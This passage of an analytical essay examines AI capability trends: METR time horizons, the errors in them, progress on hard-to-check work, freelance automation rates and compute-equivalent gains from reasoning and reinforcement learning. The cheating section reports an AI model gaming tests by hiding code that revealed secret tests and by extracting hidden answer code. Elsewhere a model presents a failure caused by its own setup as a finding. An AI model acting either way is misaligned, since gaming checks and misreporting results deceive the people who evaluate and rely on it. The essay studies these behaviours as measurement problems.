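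Suppose two agents have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and their success rates fall with task length as gradually as GPT-5's. The formula predicts success rates of 64% and 76% on an eight-hour task, and 37% and 51% on a 30-hour task. The gap is 12 to 14 percentage points throughout, so the second agent would solve about four more of the suite's 31 long tasks than the first. A few badly specified tasks could produce a difference that big.

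More runs on the same tasks would add little information. If an agent's runs were independent, about 60% of its sets of runs on a task would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Six runs on one long task therefore provide much less information about an agent than one run on each of six tasks.

Choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from taking extreme values. Barry (2026), in a METR note on modelling assumptions, reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. The January figures in the table above, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

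For a time, METR switched to a few harder tests. In September 2026, it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). Five tasks can show whether an agent can do some particularly demanding work, but they are too few to add a new point to the trend.

METR responded with a new suite, TH2, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with a few that call for judgement, on which models did less well. The first results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week,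 and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The fall in doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 is weak evidence of a further speed-up. The new figure, about 110 days, lies within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR had already given for models since 2023, and is longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024. Changing the task suite in January had moved the estimate by 34 days with hardly any change in the models. TH2 does show that growth continued past the point where the old suite could no longer measure it usefully.

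The longer tasks also made the human times less certain. If four experts each spend a week on a task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of work to get one human time. Most of the human times in TH2 are therefore estimates. This was already true of long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, where METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve that could rise at any speed but could not fall, and fitted one curve for all the models together. The curve rises fairly steadily below 2 minutes and above 30 minutes but is nearly flat in between, which means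 that a typical 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for an AI than a typical 2-minute one.

To check whether the bend was only fitting noise, they fitted the curve to four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been tested. The new curve predicted better than a straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same answer.

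Frontier models passed through this flat stretch during the speed-up of 2024. In the roughly 15 months between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 60 minutes, or 4.1 doublings. The older rate of one doubling every seven months would have produced about 2.2. About three quarters of the rise (3.1 doublings) took place below 30 minutes, in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. In the figures that Epoch AI used, the whole rise between April and October 2024 falls within that range.

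Nguyen and Fithian's own results indicate that ability still rose quickly in 2024, although discarding those doublings would leave only one for the whole 15 months and make progress that year look slower than in earlier years. Their statistical model also calculates an ability score for each AI from its results on every task, without converting anything into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line stays straight through the flat stretch, so its values there are good estimates of general ability on the suite, even though they are poor estimates of human time.

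The pace also continued after models had passed the flat stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both have horizons well above 30 minutes, and the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between them, so the flat stretch cannot explain that growth. It does make the 2024 figures less reliable if read literally, as showing that agents went from handling three-minute tasks to half-hour ones. A model that could do half of the three-minute tasks was already close to doing half of the half-hour ones.

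TH2 could have similar stretches. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue for tasks longer than those in the old suite. If difficulty were flat between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a small gain in ability would increase the horizon fivefold. If difficulty rose steeply there, the horizon would seem to stall even though models were still improving. To find out which is the case, METR would have to check how difficult agents find the tasks, because task length alone doesn't show this.

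### Errors in the human times

An error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affects the doubling time only if it is larger for some task lengths than for others. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons double and the slope of the trend stays the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and their confidence intervals widened by 14% when they included this uncertainty. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the TH2 rate.

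Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical contractor, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR also notes that its contractors are slower than people who know the project, which would make tasks look longer than they are for those people.

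ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Errors in experts' time estimates for long tasks could instead make the trend look too fast. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. Suppose the estimates were twice the true time for the long tasks that determine Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, while the times for short tasks, which METR mostly measured, were right. The horizon would then have doubled 5.5 times, or once every 5.8 months, which is still faster than the seven-month doubling time in the longer record. The risk is greater with TH2, because most of its human times are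 estimates and its longest tasks have the most influence on the latest models' horizons.

People also fail at long tasks, so a 50% success rate may not be the right standard for AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead measuring the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human contractors, which is the length at which the AI's success curve crosses the humans' curve. On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of that difference may arise because both curves slope downwards, and when their slopes are similar, a small shift in one curve moves the crossing point a long way. Once an AI is more reliable than people at every length, the curves never cross and the measure has no finite value. The measure may help to show when agents catch up with people, but its doubling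 time is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

### Successes that came from cheating

The scoring program can also be wrong about whether an agent completed the task. Agents sometimes find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, a form of reward hacking. METR looks for these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

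METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. It also thought the scaffold's prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

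Suppose an agent passes 60% of its 16-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes, and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does. If METR accepts all the passes, the agent's horizon is about 26 hours. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is just under 10 hours. The second figure could be too low, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. The two figures differ by 1.4 doublings, or about five months of progress at the TH2 rate. If newer models cheat more often, accepting the cheating runs would make the estimated doubling time too short, and counting them all as failures could make it too long.

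## Whether the gains extend to work that is hard to check

A computer can score the tasks behind METR's time horizon and most of those behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so researchers have mostly measured progress where the training helps most. Much paid work can't be checked automatically. If AI is improving more slowly at that work, forecasts of broad automation that extend trends in code and mathematics will give dates that are too early.

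### Why checking matters for training

Some work is much harder to check than other work. A computer can test a sorting program in a second. No program can reliably tell whether a logo suits a client's brief, but the client can tell in a minute. A laboratory head who picks one research project over another may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good, and may never learn what the other project would have produced.

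People could not grade enough attempts at work of this kind for reinforcement learning. If a person had spent five minutes grading each of the more than five million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made, the grading would have taken over 200 working years. A scoring model trained on a smaller number of human grades could score logos, despite the risk of reward hacking. Such a model is harder to build for research decisions, because few of them ever get a reliable grade that it could learn from.

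### Research decisions and office work

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

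The result on philosophical arguments also matters for training. If models are worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, developers who use models as graders will reward some bad arguments.

The designs improved, although none was useful to METR's staff. According to Newsroom America, METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar must therefore be lower than usefulness to the staff. The change suggests that models' judgement is improving, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a rate of progress and compare it with a doubling time.

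METR has seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A few months later, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this judgement mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. The judgement does not cover how much the model had improved on other tasks.

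Epoch AI has tested models on a wider range of office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

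If an employee had submitted any of these results, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes, so an average score of 65% does not mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. Suppose that a task has ten requirements and that a model meets each with the same independent probability. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. This rises to 14% at a probability of 82%, and to 60% at 95%. An average score can therefore rise a long way before AI completes many whole tasks, and then the number of completed tasks can rise quickly. Real requirements differ in difficulty, though, and a model that always fails the hardest one will never complete the task.

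One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why automatic checks would not catch every error. In a pilot experiment, it set the output token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran could have passed this work, but a competent researcher would have seen that the low limit had caused the missing answers.

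In November, Hong reported results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to doubt their grading.

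GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a gap that a forecaster would not have expected from their roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable scored 17 points higher than Anthropic's leading model in October, while Astra scored no higher than OpenAI's.

That comparison holds only if the tasks and rubrics stayed the same, but Epoch AI changes the set of tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers their average scores. A model that scores 100% on one task and 50% on four others averages 60%, but without the mastered task it averages 50%, with no change in its abilities.

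### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has a longer record. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created it to test whether progress on research benchmarks carries over to work with economic value. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. People at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

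The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% by July 2026 (The Decoder gives 16.1%). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Best agent | Date of launch or release | Automation rate | Successes out of 240 | Failures per success |
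|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader when the index appeared | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 1.4 |

Progress seems to have been about as fast up to June as after it, although the success rate rose by 13 percentage points up to June and by 25 more in the next five months. Most benchmark scores roughly follow a logistic curve, on which percentages rise fastest in the middle. If these scores do too, the number of failures per success is a better measure of the pace, because it falls by the same factor for every equal gain in ability. That number halved about every 2.6 months in both periods. The figure for the earlier period is rough, since two more successes at launch would have made it 3.1 months and two fewer would have made it 2.2.

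On this measure, agents improved quickly and fairly steadily on work that no program can grade. Not all of the gain came from better models. The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds for its July results, and Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which uses more inference compute. The top score also depends heavily on one model, since Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

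According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the early failures fell below professional standards and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Better tool use could fix many of the malformed files, but agents could not have reached 41.3% without also getting better at producing work that people judge to be good.

However, clients have usually decided what to make before they hire a freelancer. The index therefore tests whether agents can carry out such a decision well enough to satisfy a human judge, but provides much less evidence of whether they can make the important judgement of which project is worth doing.

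### More code, but not many more releases

If AI speeds up coding more than it speeds up the rest of software development, companies should write much more code without releasing much more software. MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) had found this pattern. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

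Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%. If the other 64% takes as long as before, a release takes 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can make about 30% more releases.

The slow 64% would include hard-to-check work, such as deciding which features users need and whether a design is sound. It would also include waiting for approvals, and work that AI could do but nobody has given it yet. The extra code may also be less useful than the code people wrote before. And because 180% was the largest effect, the typical gap may be smaller. The study is good evidence that faster coding doesn't bring an equal rise in finished software, but weak evidence about how well AI can judge.

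Workers' own estimates fall between the two figures. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI tools made their work more valuable by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

### A steady lag or a missing method

One reading of this evidence is that agents' judgement on hard-to-check work improves on the same trend as their coding, with a fairly constant lag of months or years. Pretraining exposes models to a great deal of human judgement, and reinforcement learning teaches skills, such as checking one's work and trying alternatives, that are useful well beyond mathematics. Developers can also make more work gradable by writing rubrics or collecting human ratings.

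The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for this reading. Epoch AI's experience also fits. Its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task he gave it. By October, the group was using AI for part of its routine chart-making. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for readers. In one attempt, with no feedback, it produced a video that showed creativity and judgement at about a human expert's level. Mollick also found that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. One successful video cannot show how often the model would do as well.

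METR's 2025 comparison across domains found trends similar to the one in software. Most tasks in those domains have answers or outcomes that a computer can score, so the result shows that progress extends to other subjects, but not that it extends to work without automatic checks.

The opposing view is that the judgement that research needs will require a new training method. If no one can score a decision until a year later, developers cannot run millions of attempts, and a scoring model that rates weak work highly will train a model to produce it. More of the current training would then raise coding scores but leave research judgement well short of expert level. The steady trend on WeirdML V2, where the gains of the reasoning era did not appear, is consistent with this view. So is OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on research tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

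In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and comparing the results with horizons from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is compatible with a steady lag. It is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continued, the lag would keep increasing.

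Naam's evidence for a growing gap is not yet strong. It covers only four months, and the benchmark figures are conversions from another index rather than measured horizons. They also use the 80% horizon, which is much less reliable than the 50% one. If employees hand over harder work as models improve, the internal horizon could rise slowly even while the models improve quickly.

The two views lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that agents can complete 40-hour tasks in code, but only 75-minute tasks in work that is hard to check. They would need five doublings to reach 40 hours in that work too, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling, or three years at half that speed. If progress stops until someone invents a new method, the date depends on when the method is invented.

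The freelance results are strong evidence against the strongest version of the second view, that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. They don't show whether AI will learn to choose good research directions, because nobody can grade that choice in a few minutes. Both views could be right about different kinds of work. AI may improve after a lag on work that people can judge quickly, but need new methods to improve on work that they can't. In that case, forecasters could extend the coding trend to routine office work with a delay, but not to fully automated research.

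### Measurements that would settle it

To find out whether judgement lags steadily behind coding or needs a new method to keep improving, researchers would need to give successive models the same hard-to-check tasks. The scaffold should stay the same, and graders should not know which model or person produced each piece of work. Researchers could then compare each model's judgement score with its score on checkable tasks. If judgement lags, its scores should follow the same path as coding scores, only later. If it needs a new method, its scores should level off while coding scores continue to rise.

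The comparison could take more than a year. If horizons double every 3.6 months in code and every 7.2 months elsewhere, the ratio between them doubles every 7.2 months. METR's estimates for single models can easily be off by a factor of two, so the ratio might have to grow fourfold, which would take more than 14 months, before anyone could be confident that it was growing. In the four months between June and October, it would have grown by a factor of only about 1.5.

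Researchers could save some of that time by giving today's judgement tasks to older models that companies still offer, especially those from just before and just after reasoning training arrived. If the later models are better at coding but hardly better at judgement, that would suggest that developers lack a method for improving judgement.

Repeated measurements of this kind have only just begun for research judgement. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a set of conceptual arguments and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Three weeks later, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same set of arguments. Epoch AI's two rounds were less than a month apart. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

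The Remote Labor Index is the only one of these tests with a year of numerical scores, and it may soon be too easy. If the number of failures per success continues to halve every 2.6 months, the best agent's score will pass 80% around May 2027.

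## How much reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools each added

Trend lines can show when progress sped up, but not how much each cause contributed. Estimating that requires comparing techniques as different as better prompts, search tools and reinforcement learning. Researchers usually compare them by estimating how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement as each technique.

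### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement. To calculate it, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, score a model trained with compute C, both with and without the technique. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the score achieved with it. The gain is C′/C.

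Suppose a company's ordinary models score 30% on a science test after 10^24 arithmetic operations of training, 50% after 10^25 and 70% after 10^26. The company gives the middle model reasoning training, and its score rises from 50% to 70%. That matches the ordinary model trained with 10 times as many operations, so the gain is 10. If the score had risen only to 60%, the gain would be about 3, because a logistic curve through the three scores reaches 60% at about 3 × 10^25 operations. If it had risen to 90%, the gain would be about 400, but this figure would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because the company has never trained an ordinary model with that many operations.

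A gain measured on one test may not carry over to others. Giving a model a calculator can improve its arithmetic as much as a huge training run would, but it doesn't help with translation, whereas more pretraining helps with most tasks.

### Tools, prompts and scaffolds

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. Most of their figures are lower bounds, because they looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so tool use helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

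| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An early agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
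| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake because they come from different models and tests, and two techniques may correct the same errors. Davidson and colleagues did not settle how much the techniques would add in combination.

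There is less evidence on how much tools and scaffolds add to current agents. When METR changed its testing software, some models' time horizons changed on its original tasks, but there was little difference on newer ones. Their effect is also harder to isolate now, because developers train models to do work that scaffolds used to do. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning to summarise its progress when it runs out of room for text. Removing that training to measure the effect of the summaries would change much else about the model.

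### What reasoning was worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning. They fitted a logistic curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, and used it to calculate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. They repeated this with two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train these models.

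Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gain is worth roughly a year of progress. That is close to the nine-month jump between Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models also improved faster after that jump, which neither figure explains.

The gain varied greatly between benchmarks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics probably gained more partly because its answers can be checked, but reasoning models also did better on a test of open-ended, creative answers. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that gains little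 is probably higher than 10%.

These estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. Ho and Berg assumed, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Their curve could also understate the gain. OpenAI's algorithms improved as its models grew, so some progress from better algorithms is counted as progress from compute.

Ho and colleagues' combined scale offers a rough check. In its original units, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. That rise of 0.49 took two years of better algorithms and about ten times the pretraining compute, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. The score rises by 0.51 from GPT-4o to o1 at its high effort setting. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, reasoning therefore added about as much as the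 step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

### More training or longer thinking

Reinforcement learning can improve the steps in a chain of thought and teach a model to make good use of a much longer chain. To separate the two effects, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched on and off, and attributed roughly half the gain to each. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the half they attributed to training came from longer answers. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two models at equal length and attributes most of the gain to longer thinking, with chains up to about 30 times as long.

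When OpenAI announced o1, it published curves showing how the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute. By Ord's reading, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, ten times more reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times more inference compute.

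Ord's rule is based on only a few data points, and OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from its original charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that training methods have probably improved a lot since o1 and o3.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a much fuller account of how reinforcement learning scales. They spent over 400,000 hours of chip time training models, mainly on mathematics problems, and found that the share solved follows an S-shaped curve:

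R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 chip-hours. It reaches 40% after 2,000 chip-hours, 56% after 20,000 and almost 60% after 200,000, so the first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds 3.

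The curve predicts well within a single training run. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the curve's ceiling applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it too. Developers can also switch to harder problems when the model stops learning from the old ones. A levelling curve therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning in general can no longer improve models.

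### Who pays for longer thinking

A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference compute every time someone uses the model. Suppose a model costs $1 million to train by reinforcement learning and answers 20 billion questions a year at 1 cent each. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold would cost an extra $9 million once. By Ord's rule, tripling the inference compute per question would give the same gain, but it would add $400 million a year.

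This made early reinforcement learning good value. But once it costs as much as pretraining, at $100 million each, another tenfold increase raises the total training cost from $200 million to $1.1 billion. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reasoning to come from longer thinking, which raises the cost of each answer.

The higher cost may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. If costs fall fivefold a year, a threefold rise in the cost of an answer disappears in about eight months. Users who always want the best available model would still pay the higher price.

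Inference spending can also rise because agents take on larger tasks. If an agent spends $3 on a one-hour task and $30 on a ten-hour task, its cost relative to a human's wage is the same for both. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that gains should be attributed to inference scaling only when cost rises relative to human labour, because only those gains bring AI closer to being too expensive to use. It suggests that most of the progress in 2025 came from agents taking on larger tasks at a similar relative cost, though the curves it uses to explain the idea are invented. If the paper is right, rising inference costs are a much weaker reason to expect a slowdown.

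### Why the fast trend might be temporary

Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. That can't continue once it takes up a large share. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, made this argument in May 2025. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, released four months earlier, while the total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The article predicted that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with the total within perhaps a year, and then slow to the same rate of growth.

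Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year, while the whole budget grows fourfold. Its share then multiplies by 2.5 each year, reaching 2.5% after one year, 6% after two, 16% after three and 39% after four, and passing half after 4.3 years. If reinforcement learning instead grew as fast as it did between o1 and o3, its share would pass half in under nine months.

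| Share of the budget at the start | Tenfold growth every year | Tenfold every six months | Tenfold every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 4.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 6 months | 3 to 4 months |

The table, which gives the time until reinforcement learning takes half the budget, shows that the date of the slowdown depends heavily on two numbers that companies rarely publish. Even for DeepSeek, which published more than most, estimates of the starting share differ. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute, while Epoch AI uses an estimate of about 20% for the closely related R1. Some of the difficulty is that the share can be measured in either chip-hours or operations. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20% of their peak speed in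 reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35% in pretraining, so the share is usually larger in chip-hours than in operations.

If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings an equal gain, the size of the slowdown depends on how fast that compute was growing before. Fourfold growth a year is 0.6 of a tenfold step, so a company that had been increasing its compute tenfold a year would get 60% of its earlier yearly gain from reinforcement learning. A company that had been increasing it tenfold every four months, or three steps a year, would get only 20%.

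Ord is more pessimistic. By November 2025, Ord estimates, companies had increased reinforcement learning about a million times while at most doubling their total training costs, but the next millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million. Ord also calculates that matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take about a millionfold increase. That jump took roughly 100 times more pretraining, which earlier studies suggest is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's rule, achieving the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. The result is very sensitive to the rule. If a better training method doubled the slope of the curve, the required increase would fall to a thousandfold. Epoch AI notes that the best method tested by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a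 much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

### No clear slowdown by the end of 2026

Some companies reached the point where the slowdown should begin roughly when Josh You expected. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Cursor's Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, used more compute after pretraining than during it. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point but had not reached it. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the resources needed for the later stages of frontier training as rapidly moving out of most researchers' reach, much as those for pretraining had by early 2023.

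The main measures do not show the slowdown in ability. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 11 points between late April and mid-November 2026, and revisions to the scale explain only about 2 of those. At the slower rate of models without reasoning training, it would have risen by about 3. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the Remote Labor Index show no slowdown either.

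This evidence is stronger against a slowdown that began early in 2026 than against one that began in the summer. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months since July instead of every 3.6, it would have grown 1.6-fold by early December instead of 2.6-fold. METR's estimate for a single model can be wrong by more than that difference. The slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October might be a weak early sign of a slowdown.

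Reinforcement learning might also keep improving models after it has become expensive. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times more of it to the same pretrained model, and reports that performance on its own coding benchmark kept climbing. This is one company's result in coding, a field well suited to automatic checks. Josh You had also allowed for continued progress, since better data and algorithms might have caused much of the earlier gain.

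So far, the forecast has been right about compute at some companies but not about ability. Its arithmetic still holds, because no part of a budget can grow faster than the whole for long. It is weaker in assuming that progress depends mainly on how fast reinforcement learning grows. Companies also had another source of gains to return to.

### The return of pretraining

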